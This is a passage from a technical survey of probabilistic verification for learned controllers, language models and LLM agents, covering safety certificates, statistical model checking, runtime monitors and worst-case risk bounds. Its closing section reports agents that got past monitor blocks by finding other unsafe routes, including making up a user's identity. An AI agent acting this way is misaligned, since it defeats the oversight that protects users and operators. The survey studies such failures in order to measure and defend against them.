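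These bounds can be far too high. Suppose the vehicle moves 1 metre closer to the obstacle in each step and the boxes are 2 metres wide. Some states in the box for 10 to 12 metres move into the box for 8 to 10. The abstract model records only which box the vehicle is in, so the vehicle can move into the next box again at the next step. A vehicle that starts at 12 metres takes twelve steps to hit the obstacle, but in the abstract model it can do so in six.

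This error disappears with boxes 1 metre wide, but halving the width in every dimension greatly increases the number of boxes. The state of a cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, consists of four numbers, so the number of boxes grows by a factor of 16. For a drone whose state consists of twelve numbers, the factor is 4,096. MOSAIC therefore refines its boxes step by step. Bacci and Parker tested it on a cartpole and a pendulum.

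*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to networks that choose actions at random, which can help against an opponent who would exploit a predictable policy. The probability of each action varies across the states in a box, so the finite model is an interval model.

### Certificates for continuous states

Another exhaustive method needs no boxes. The analyst looks for a function V that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

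- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the average value of V after one step is no higher than its present value.

If such a function exists, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start. If each run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average of V over all runs never rises above its starting value. After n steps, V is at least 1 on every run that has become unsafe and at least 0 on the rest, so the share of unsafe runs is at most the starting value. This holds for every n, so it also covers runs of unlimited length. A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale.

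For example, suppose a vehicle is dropping back from the car in front. Each second, the gap changes by a random amount between −1 and +2 metres, with all values equally likely, and a gap of 0 or less is a collision. One candidate is V(x) = e^(−ax), where x is the gap in metres and a is a positive number that the analyst can choose. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the gap is 0 or less. In one step, its average is multiplied by

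(e^a − e^(−2a)) / (3a).

The third condition requires this factor to be at most 1:

| a | Factor per step | V at a gap of 5 metres | Valid certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.861 | 0.0067 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.985 | 0.00055 | yes |
| 2 | 1.228 | 0.000045 | no |

When a = 1.5, the probability of a collision from a gap of 5 metres is at most 0.00055, and the same formula gives a bound for any other gap. When a = 1, the bound is still correct but 12 times as high. The table of upper bounds that certified a collision probability of 0.0211 for the five-state vehicle works the same way, but with a list of numbers instead of a formula.

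A bound for runs of unlimited length is useful only if the system tends to get safer. If the vehicle stopped dropping back at 50 metres, a long enough series of bad steps would eventually occur, so it would collide with probability 1. In that case, the analyst can set a time limit of k steps and allow the average of V to rise by a small amount c per step. The probability of a collision within k steps is then at most the starting value of V plus ck. With a = 1.5, c is so small that a billion steps add less than 10^−20 to the 0.00055.

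### A network proposes and a verifier checks

For realistic systems, the right formula for a certificate is too hard to guess. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to train a neural network to be the certificate. A learner fits the network to a finite sample of states, with a penalty wherever it breaks one of the certificate's conditions. A verifier then searches the whole continuous state space for a violation, using an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to formulas about real numbers. If the solver finds a violation, the learner adds that state to its sample and trains again. If the solver proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

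Suppose the learner proposes the formula with a = 2. The verifier could reject it by returning a gap of 3 metres, where V is 0.0025 but its average after one step is 0.0030. The learner can guess by any method, however unreliable, because the guarantee depends only on the verifier.

The same loop can train a controller together with the certificate that proves it safe. Abate and coworkers released a tool for this called Fossil. If the loop finds no certificate, the system may still be safe, because most of the known conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

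Abate recommends certificates partly because finite abstractions scale badly. Algorithms either take a long time to build a small abstraction or quickly build an enormous one. Certificates avoid this, but the SMT solver also has trouble scaling, and it needs a complete formula for how the system behaves. Some recent work drops the solver and uses the training samples to calculate a PAC guarantee for the certificate. This removes the need for a formula but makes the result statistical, like a sampling tool's.

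Exhaustive methods are best suited to controllers that read a few numbers and act on well-understood physics. They are poorly suited to controllers that rely on a camera, because they would need a formula for how a street turns into pixels, and no such formula exists for real streets.

### Sampling with the network in the loop

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues used sampling to avoid analysing the inside of the network. Their method, deep statistical model checking, starts from a Markov decision process that describes the task. Whenever a simulated run reaches a choice, the simulator gives the network the current state and takes the action it outputs. Using the network as the strategy turns the decision process into a Markov chain that any statistical model checker can sample.

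Letting the network choose the actions means the simulator no longer has to pick them at random, as long as the network makes all the choices. Any choices that belong to an attacker are still unresolved. The network's size, like the number of states, affects only the time per run. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the method works on black-box networks but requires a formal, executable model of the task. Gros and colleagues tested it on Racetrack, a grid game in which a car has to reach the goal in as few moves as possible without hitting a wall.

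Later methods replace the formal model with a general driving or flight simulator. The simulator allows much richer environments, but each run takes longer, so much recent work focuses on getting more information from each run.

### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, reduces the amount of testing by proving part of the claim. The analyst divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, with an assumption and a guarantee. For the radar in their emergency brake, the assumption is that the car in front is wide enough, and the guarantee is that the measured distance is within a stated error. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulated runs, a proof in the proof assistant Lean, or an explicit assumption by the analyst.

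The brake uses the median of its three distance sensors. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a given error, so is the median, regardless of the camera's reading. This is because the median of three numbers never falls outside the range spanned by any two of them. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The conditions for both sensor guarantees hold in 35% of the simulated situations, so these need no testing, and the tool can spend all its simulation time on the other 65%.

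When two contracts must both hold, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. If the distance estimate is accurate in at least 96% of runs and the brakes slow the car enough in at least 99%, both happen in at least 95%. The worst case occurs when the two failures never happen in the same run. The chances that the evidence is misleading add in the same way, so 99.9% confidence in each bound gives 99.8% confidence in the result.

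After eight hours of computation, ScenicProver showed that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when it tested all situations alike. It needed only 15 minutes to exceed the bound that those tests gave in eight hours. In a second study, where a drone had to fly along a wall in wind, the proofs covered 53% of situations, and the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, at 99.9% confidence.

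Vin and colleagues assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, but this matters little because adding the two permitted errors of 0.1% each still gives 99.8% confidence without that assumption. The manufacturers' guarantees matter much more, because the proof relies on them in the 35% of situations that nobody tests. Vin and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that full braking slows the car enough in 99% of cases.

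Both studies simulate perception instead of using a trained network. The simulated camera adds a small random error to the true distance, and the drone's visual position estimate works similarly. The results show that combining evidence saves computation, but they are not evidence of how a real camera network behaves. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantee is for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

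The proofs are becoming quicker to write. The proofs for the brake took a long time to write by hand, whereas Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the ones for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI can't produce a false guarantee. Language models now write formal proofs of ordinary code at scale, including proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Such proofs cover the code around a learned component, not the component itself.

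### Building long drives from short ones

In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) save simulation time by reusing runs. They simulate a neural driving controller separately on a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve, then use these runs to estimate what would happen on longer routes, such as a straight road followed by an intersection.

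One of their properties is that the car nearly stops at most once. Suppose 80% of runs on the straight road contain no near-stop and 20% contain one. At the intersection, 70% contain none, 25% contain one and 5% contain more than one. The probability of at most one near-stop on the whole route is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90. An automaton carries the count of near-stops from one part of the route to the next.

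This calculation is correct only if cars enter the intersection the same way in both cases. A car that has just nearly stopped, for example, arrives more slowly than one that starts a separate simulation there. The method corrects for this with importance sampling, giving more weight to intersection runs whose starting states resemble those in which cars leave the straight road. It also assumes that the controller's actions depend only on the current state, so it would not suit a network whose actions also depend on earlier images.

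They compared the method with direct simulation for seven routes and four properties, which makes 28 pairs. Direct simulation used 1,000 runs for each route, and the new method used 1,000 for each of the four parts. The gap is the difference between the two estimated probabilities:

| Property | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| At most one near-stop | 0.041 | 0.078 |
| Never slow for more than three steps in a row | 0.030 | 0.054 |
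| At some point fast, then slow, then fast again | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| At some point steers hard for three steps in a row | 0.053 | 0.116 |

The two estimates differed most on a route with the last three parts in random order, where direct simulation gave 0.310 and the new method 0.426. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this to the joins between the parts. If few of the separate runs start in states that cars actually arrive in, the weighted estimate depends on only those few runs.

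Most of the estimates are close, but sampling noise doesn't explain all of the gaps. With 1,000 runs, the 95% margin of a direct estimate is at most about 0.03, and eight of the 28 gaps are above 0.05. The first two properties are safety requirements. On the five routes with a fixed order, the new method gave a higher probability of meeting them than direct simulation did in nine of the ten cases, which made the controller look safer. These cases share many of the same runs, though, so they may reflect one common error.

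With 15 minutes of computing time for each method, the new method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average as direct simulation. Its estimates differed by 0.029 from its own estimate with 1,000 runs, while those of direct simulation differed by 0.039 from its own. Because each method is compared with itself, these figures don't reveal a constant bias. When the 15 minutes had to cover all four parts, the new method's advantage almost vanished (0.038 against 0.039). The benefit therefore comes from using the same runs for many routes.

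The results also depend heavily on the simulated conditions. On a straight road followed by an intersection, the car met the requirement to avoid nearly stopping in 66.5% of direct simulations. When the straight road was followed by a curve, an intersection or a roundabout, picked at random, the figure was 97.7%. If the three were equally likely, a 66.5% rate at intersections would limit the second figure to about 89%, even if the car never nearly stopped on the other two. In that case, the simulated intersections, or the way cars entered them, must have differed between the two sets of simulations.

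### From the simulator to the robot

Few studies verify a controller in simulation and then test it on a physical machine. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, did both with a cartpole and a four-rotor drone. They start with a simple controller and a region of starting states from which it is provably safe under a linear model of the machine. They then train a neural controller for this region and check it by sampling. If it passes, they enlarge the region and repeat. If it fails, they add the failed runs to the training set.

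A controller passes only if no sampled run contains a violation. The permitted violation probability and the chance of error are both set to 1%, which requires 459 runs without a violation if the analyst fixes the number in advance. The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of the proven one for the cartpole and 224.04 times for the drone. Because the cartpole's state has four dimensions and the drone's has twelve, both factors correspond to a region about 57% wider in each dimension.

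Controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning did not pass even on the original regions, where they violated the safety limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of cartpole runs and 5.3% to 47.6% of drone runs.

The stated confidence covers only the last test. A controller that fails gets more training and another test, so the chance that an unsafe controller passes can grow with each round. If 50 controllers in a row each had a violation probability just above 1%, the chance that at least one would pass is about 39%. Dividing the permitted error among the tests, as Ashok and colleagues do among their rounds, would keep the overall chance within the permitted error.

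On the real machines, the neural controllers did better than the controller with the mathematical proof. From the largest starting displacement, the cartpole controller trained with added noise settled after 85 of 1,000 steps, and the proven one after 967. When a large fan blew at the drone, the proven controller failed, while both neural controllers completed the course. The proof covered only what the linear model described. In this case, a statistical result from a more realistic simulator predicted real behaviour better than a proof about a simpler model.

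Curcio and colleagues also tried the controllers from the first stage of training. These had passed the statistical test for the small region, but the cartpole version trained without noise could not balance the pole, and neither drone version could complete its course in a second, more detailed simulator. This doesn't contradict the guarantees, which apply only to the first simulator and to starting states from the small region. The real-world tests are too few to bound a failure rate. Showing with the same confidence that the real drone fails at most 1% of the time would take 459 flights without a failure.

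### What happens in fog

All these results depend on a distribution of inputs: the faults in the fault model, the weather in the simulator, the speeds at which cars enter an intersection. In fog, the detector in the five-state chain might miss the obstacle at "approach" with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The vehicle that always goes fast has the same miss rate, so if nothing else changes, the collision probability is again 0.0630, which is three times the original 0.0210 and above a limit of 5%.

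If a share f of all drives takes place in fog, the overall probability is about 0.0210 + 0.0419f. If 10% of drives take place in fog, the probability is 0.025, and the vehicle meets the limit. In a harbour where 80% do, it is 0.055, and the same vehicle and software fail. The probability exceeds the limit when f is above about 69%.

Averages can also mislead even when the proportion of fog is right. With 10% fog, the average miss rate at "approach" is 0.12. Using this figure in the chain gives nearly the right collision probability, but it gives a probability of 0.00063 for at least two late detections in one drive, when the true value is 0.00078. A vehicle that has had one late detection is more likely to be in fog, and so more likely to have another, but the single chain has no state that records the weather.

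### Errors that persist from one image to the next

For a detector that examines many images per second, this effect can be enormous, because consecutive images are almost the same. Suppose a vehicle hits a pedestrian if it misses them in the first five images, and that the detector misses 10% of all images. The risk depends on how these misses are spread:

| How the misses occur | Probability of five misses |
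|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.00001 |
| With probability 0.8 after a miss and 0.022 after a detection | 0.041 |
| In every image for 2% of pedestrians, and independently for the rest | 0.020 |

A benchmark that counts misses per image would give all three detectors the same score, but the second is about 4,000 times as dangerous as the first.

A Markov chain can represent the second detector if the modeller adds a state that records whether it missed the last image. The third detector is harder to represent because its misses depend on the kind of pedestrian. Perhaps it can't recognise people in dark coats. After a miss, it misses the next image with probability 0.27. A chain with this figure gives a probability of 0.0005 for five misses, which is 40 times too low. The record of the last image only partly indicates the kind of pedestrian, so the modeller has to know that there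 are two kinds to get the right answer.

Sampling has an advantage here because a statistical model checker counts whole runs, so the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. But the simulator has to produce these dependent errors. It can do so if it shows the real network realistic images with enough people in dark coats. A simulator that adds random noise to the true position produces only the dependence that somebody programmed into it. In the drone study by Vin and colleagues, satellite reception quality stays the same throughout a run, but the measurement errors are new at every step.

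### Ranges, stated conditions and monitors

One option is to use a range for each uncertain probability. If the miss rate at "approach" is between 0.1 and 0.3, an interval model gives a collision probability between 0.0210 and 0.0630. This result is less precise than a single value, but it does not depend on the share of fog.

Ranges can also cover errors that persist, but the range has to include the miss rate after every possible history. For the second detector in the table, it would have to run from 0.022 to 0.8. The worst-case probability of five misses in a row is then 0.8^5, or about 0.33, while the true probability is 0.041. This bound is safe but may be too high to be useful.

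Analysts can also state the conditions under which the result holds, for example that visibility is at least 100 metres. ScenicProver lists the tests, proofs and assumptions behind each guarantee, so a regulator can see which of them might fail in a foggy harbour. If analysts record the results separately for each kind of weather, they can recalculate the total for a new mix of weather without new runs, which is how the figure of 0.055 was calculated.

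Stated conditions help only if somebody notices when they no longer hold. A monitor can detect this while the system runs and switch to a simpler, safer controller. Suppose half of all drives take place in fog, which gives a collision probability of 0.042. If a monitor recognises 90% of the foggy drives and slows the vehicle enough to make them as safe as clear ones, the probability falls to 0.023. However, the monitor may itself be a learned component, in which case its recognition rate also depends on the conditions under which it was measured.

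A monitor can track the miss rate as well as the weather. Wald's sequential test, with an error rate of 1% in each direction, detects a rise in the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.3 after about 30 approaches on average. But the vehicle must be able to identify afterwards which obstacles it missed, for example from its radar.

Conformal methods use recorded errors to predict the size of the next one, without a model of the network. Suppose an engineer records the largest error of the distance estimate in each of 99 drives and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the next drive comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th recorded error, say 1.8 metres. This bound holds even if errors persist within a drive, because the engineer uses only the largest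 error from each drive.

An exhaustive tool can then treat the distance estimate as an unresolved choice among values within 1.8 metres of the true distance. If it finds a worst-case collision probability of 0.01, the total collision probability is at most 0.06, because the error exceeds 1.8 metres in at most 5% of drives. This lets exhaustive methods include a camera without a formula for its images. The method is not much use for very rare failures, since reducing the 5% to one in a million takes about a million recorded drives.

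The guarantee also requires the next drive to resemble the recorded ones. If all 99 recorded drives were in clear weather, the error on a foggy drive is likely to be among the largest recorded errors or above them all, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds. If some of the recorded drives were foggy, the engineer can give them more weight to match the new conditions, but reweighting can't account for weather that is missing from the recordings.

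## Language models and agents built on them

Exhaustive methods are hard to apply to systems with cameras because nobody has a formula for the images that a street will produce. Language models are easier to handle this way because their output probabilities are explicit. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks the next token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

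This process is a Markov chain whose states are prefixes, each consisting of the prompt and the text so far. The next move depends only on the current state because the state contains the whole history. Every move makes the text longer, so no state can recur and the chain is a tree. A model checker can compute each probability once, working back from the complete texts to the prompt, without value iteration.

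The obstacle is size. With a vocabulary of 2,700 tokens, there are about 4 × 10^68 possible texts of 20 tokens.

### Keeping the likely part of the tree

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) kept only the most probable tokens at each step, taking them in order of probability until their total reached a set share, such as 0.9, or their number reached a limit. The probability of the remaining tokens goes to an extra final state. The user supplies a measure that gives each text a whole number, such as a count of male and female words, and Storm checks PCTL properties of these numbers. In tests on models including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym could change the results considerably.

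For Gemma, the three most probable tokens together had a probability of about 0.9 on average. If a tree keeps three tokens and 0.9 of the probability at every step, it contains 59,049 texts after ten tokens, but these account for only 35% of the probability. A finding that the model never produces biased text would apply only to those texts.

The same researchers later worked out what a partial tree proves about the whole model. The tool of Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, cuts any token with a probability below 0.5%, any text with a total probability below 0.0001, and any text still unfinished after 20 tokens. Let r be the probability of the kept complete texts that have some property, and c the total probability that the tool cut. The true probability p of the property then satisfies

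r ≤ p ≤ r + c.

The lower bound holds because every kept text has the same probability in the tree as in the model. The upper bound holds because any other text with the property must pass through one of the cuts. The tool also abandons texts that break the output format, but these don't count towards c because they can never become valid.

Suppose a model plans how to make a metal part, and a correct plan must start with a step that gives the part its shape. The model's first step is casting with probability 0.95, forging with probability 0.046, and grinding, a finishing step, with probability 0.004. If every plan that starts with casting or forging continues correctly, the tool finds that the probability of a correctly ordered plan is between 0.996 and 1.

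The kept tree gives a wrongly ordered plan a probability of 0, even though one plan in 250 starts with grinding. A zero means only that no kept text contains a violation, and the tool cuts the least likely texts first. The analyst can still use the upper bound, which here is 0.004.

### A planner with perfect test accuracy

Spieker and colleagues tested the method on a small GPT-2 model that other researchers had trained for this kind of planning. The model turns a description of a part into a sequence of manufacturing steps. Its eight versions were trained on between 1% and 70% of the 7,840 possible descriptions.

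Test accuracy is the share of test parts for which the model gives the correct plan when it always picks the most probable token. The last column in the table is the share of test parts for which the tool could prove at least a 90% chance of a correctly ordered plan:

| Training data | Test accuracy | Average states per tree | Probability of kept valid plans | Parts with proven ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
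| 1% | 47.8% | 934 | 0.128 | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 55 | 0.629 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 16 | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 16 | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 16 | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 18 | 0.974 | 100% |

With 15% of the data, the planner made no mistakes on the test set when it always picked the most probable token, but the valid plans kept in the tree had an average combined probability of only 0.907. Sampling each token according to the model's probabilities would therefore give a plan outside the tree 9.3% of the time. Such a plan may still be valid, so the average probability of a valid plan is between 0.907 and 1. Cutting 0.65% of the probability at each of 15 tokens would be enough to cause this gap.

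For the version trained on 70% of the data, lowering the cutoff from 0.5% to 0.01% reduced the lost probability only from about 2.5% to 1.9%. Spieker and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to valid alternative plans that are each very unlikely, but the tool did not examine these plans, so its results can't confirm that they are valid. They also tried adding back the most important cut branches, and five rounds of this reduced the median loss from 4.8% to 3.5% for the version trained on 30%.

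In the versions trained on at least 10% of the data, the tool found no wrongly ordered plans. The bound limits the average probability of such plans to 2.6% in the last version and 9.3% in the version trained on 15%. Sampling could give a better bound. If 299 plans for randomly chosen parts were all correctly ordered, the probability of a wrong order would be below 1% with 95% confidence.

The tree is more useful when a violation remains after the cuts, because a shortest-path search can find the most likely violation. In the version trained on 1% of the data, this was a plan that began with grinding and had a probability of 0.0035. Sampling would take about 290 attempts on average to find it.

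The tree can also predict the effect of generating several plans and choosing one. If a single plan is acceptable with probability p, at least one of N independent plans is acceptable with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Spieker and colleagues applied this formula to the weakest version at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. With ten plans per part, nearly every part would get at least one correctly ordered plan, which a simple program could identify. But the ten would include the correct plan for only 56% of parts, compared with 47% when the model always picks the most probable token, and identifying that plan would require knowing the answer.

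### Molecules and longer texts

The second test used an 87-million-parameter GPT-2 model that generates molecules in SMILES, a text notation for atoms and bonds. Spieker and colleagues gave it 200 short prompts, such as a single carbon atom, and used the chemistry program RDKit to check whether each completed string described a possible molecule.

For 90 of the prompts, the kept tree contained at least one valid molecule. In these trees, complete texts had an average total probability of 0.248 and valid molecules had 0.084, so about 66% of the probability on complete texts was on invalid molecules.

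The 66% figure covers only the kept quarter of the model's output. The remaining texts could be valid or invalid, so the true probability of a valid molecule for these prompts could be anywhere from 8% to 84%. The kept texts are unusually short and likely, and longer ones may be valid at a higher or lower rate. The figure also leaves out 94 prompts for which every complete text in the tree was invalid.

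The trees had 13,150 states on average. Building one took about eight minutes, and checking it in PRISM took 43 seconds. Keeping only texts with a probability of at least 0.0001 prevents the tree from growing much larger. The probabilities of all texts of a given length sum to at most 1, so at most 10,000 of them can be kept.

But the same limit makes the method useless for long texts. Suppose a model generates 500-token answers and assigns each chosen token a probability of 0.95. A complete answer has a probability of about 7 × 10^−12. The tool would cut every answer before the end, so the resulting range would be 0 to 1. Spieker and colleagues have not yet tried the method on texts much longer than 20 tokens.

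### Markov chains fitted to agents

In an agent, a language model reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a robot arm, reads the result, and continues. A single run can involve many thousands of tokens, and the tool results don't come from the model's probabilities, so building a prefix tree is infeasible. Some researchers instead assign each step of a run to one of a few abstract states and fit a Markov chain to recorded runs.

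Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use such a chain to predict danger. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The states are combinations of true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The monitor estimates the transition probabilities from 30 recorded runs and uses PRISM to compute the probability of staying safe from each state. If this falls below a threshold, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Here are some of the results for household agents based on GPT-4o-mini:

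| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

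A monitor can be a useful alarm even if its probabilities are wrong. Wang and colleagues calculate that limiting the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to 100,000 for the household tasks, far more than 30. Even this calculation assumes that the future depends only on the current abstract state, which they name as a main threat to their results but do not test.

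The Markov assumption is doubtful for a language model because anything earlier in the text can affect the next token. If an agent has misread its instructions, for example, every attempt at a tool call may fail. A chain with one state for "trying the call" would greatly underestimate the probability of a long series of failures, and more recordings would not correct this. The chain would need a separate state for having misread the instructions, which the recorded facts may not reveal.

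*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two tests that a fitted chain should pass before anyone uses it:

- The order test compares the chain with one in which the next state depends on the last two states, with a penalty for the extra parameters.
- The fit test compares the number of steps that successful runs take in the chain and in the recordings.

The order test was essential. On 15 sets of simulated runs in which the next state depended on the last two states, the fit test rejected none of the chains and the order test rejected all of them. On 30 sets in which the next state depended only on the current state, both tests accepted every chain.

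However, the order test includes only one extra step of history. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file at the start, does twenty routine steps, and then writes an email. The file may affect whether the agent leaks anything, but the last two states before the email are the same regardless of the file. A chain that omits the file could therefore pass both tests.

The paper also checked fitted chains against held-out runs for seven kinds of agent. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. But all these runs came from simulated Markov chains with added noise, so the check shows only that the method can recover a chain when there is one. The paper leaves tests on recordings of real agents to future work.

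*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentGuard, a 2025 system that learns a Markov decision process and checks probabilities on it while the agent runs. Continual learning can keep this model up to date when the agent's behaviour changes, but it can't supply history that the states leave out.

### What a simulation costs

Sampling avoids this problem because every run uses the real language model with its full text, but each run takes a lot of computation. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much, using the Schelling model, a classic simulation of segregation. Residents of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In one version, a single resident uses a small language model to judge from short messages which neighbours are similar.

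The statistical model checker MultiVeStA estimated the average share of satisfied residents at each of 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.1 wide. This required 20 simulations with the language model and 20 without it. The 20 without it took about 2 seconds in total, and the 20 with it took 8,917 seconds (about two and a half hours). Each simulation with the language model made 61 calls to it, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

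Twenty runs were enough because the share of satisfied residents varied little from run to run. The two versions gave statistically indistinguishable results, but this is weak evidence that language models leave such simulations unchanged, because the model controlled only one resident out of about 320. Its mistakes could directly change the share by at most 0.3 percentage points. MultiVeStA also set the number of runs with a stopping rule that Budde and colleagues classed as unsound.

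For a yes-or-no property, 20 runs provide much less information. At the same speed of about 446 seconds per run, one machine would need the following times for results with 95% confidence:

| Result | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability below 14%, if no run has a violation | 20 | 2.5 hours |
| Violation probability below 1%, if no run has a violation | 299 | 37 hours |
| Any probability to within 0.01 | 9,701 | 50 days |
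| Violation probability below one in a million, if no run has a violation | 3 million | 42 years |

More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Importance splitting could reduce it, since a program can easily save the text so far and restart the model from there. To restart an agent, the program would also have to restore every file, web page or account the agent had changed.

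Some runs may never finish, and an analyst who leaves them out can get a biased estimate, as with Younes's recordings that stopped too early. Before the main experiment, Blando and colleagues tested four sizes of the language model on simple versions of the task, and the two smallest sometimes gave wrong answers or got stuck while writing one.

The runs must also represent the tasks the agent will face. Suppose an agent succeeds on 72% of attempts. If all attempts are independent, it succeeds five times in a row 19% of the time, and at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time. But if it always succeeds on 72% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both figures are 72%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that differences between tasks always raise the first figure and lower the second. An analyst who wants to predict performance on new tasks should therefore sample many tasks instead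 of repeating a few.

### Checks that fail together

Agents often run with automatic checks, such as a program that removes personal data from a file before the agent sends it. The failure rates of two checks don't determine how often both miss the same problem. If each check misses 5% of problems and their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of problems. If they always miss the same problems, both miss 5%, which is 20 times as many.

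*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) calculates the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the individual error rates, whatever the dependence between the errors. Its monitor makes this calculation before each action that could break a rule, and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

In one of their examples, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B, and emails the result to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, the redaction fails with probability 0.1, and file B is sensitive with probability 0.2:

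| Event | If independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted file A is still sensitive | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Merged file is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

In the worst case, the redaction fails only when file A is sensitive, and never when file B is sensitive. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would stop this email only if it used the worst-case risk.

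For longer runs, a linear program can find the exact worst case by assigning a probability to every combination of facts. With n facts there are up to 2^n combinations, which is too many for a monitor that has to answer quickly. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a semidefinite program that tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. The program allows every set of these probabilities that a real distribution can produce, but also some that no distribution can, so the maximum it computes can be too high but never too low.

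The test used recorded agent runs small enough for the exact worst case to be computed, with randomly generated failure rates. On a benchmark of shell commands, with a limit of 50%, a sampling method that assumed independence blocked only 70% of the runs whose exact worst case was over the limit. The new method blocked all of them and no others, taking about 0.2 seconds per run on average. The test measures how well the method approximates the worst case, not how many real leaks it would prevent.

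Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. Suppose an agent merges ten files that each contain a secret with probability 5%. The merged file contains a secret with probability 40% if the files are independent, but only 5% if they are all copies. With no assumption about how the files are related, the probability could be as high as 50%, or 100% with twenty files. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 1 on long runs even when each risk is small. Their method can use known correlations to lower the bound, but someone has to justify those correlations.

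The failure rates must also be accurate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest measuring them on test data and using the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval. They assume that attackers can't influence how often a check fails. If an attacker can word a document so that the redaction program misses a secret, a rate measured on ordinary documents no longer applies.

### How much researchers have tried

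Few studies have applied probabilistic methods to agents. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Thirteen relied mainly on temporal logic, and only one, ProbGuard, relied mainly on a probabilistic model. The count is incomplete, because a later repeat of the search found ten earlier papers that the first search had missed, including AgentGuard.

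The verified systems in the survey handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, whereas fixing a bug in a large program can take hundreds. The formal requirements can also be wrong, and a model checker can't detect that a valid formula has the wrong meaning. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated tasks into a formal planning language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

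Checking actions one at a time can also leave the whole task unsafe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for users. Monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often found another unsafe route, for example by making up a user's identity to get past a check. The query `P=? [ (not violation) U completed ]` would measure the probability that an agent completes the task without an earlier violation.
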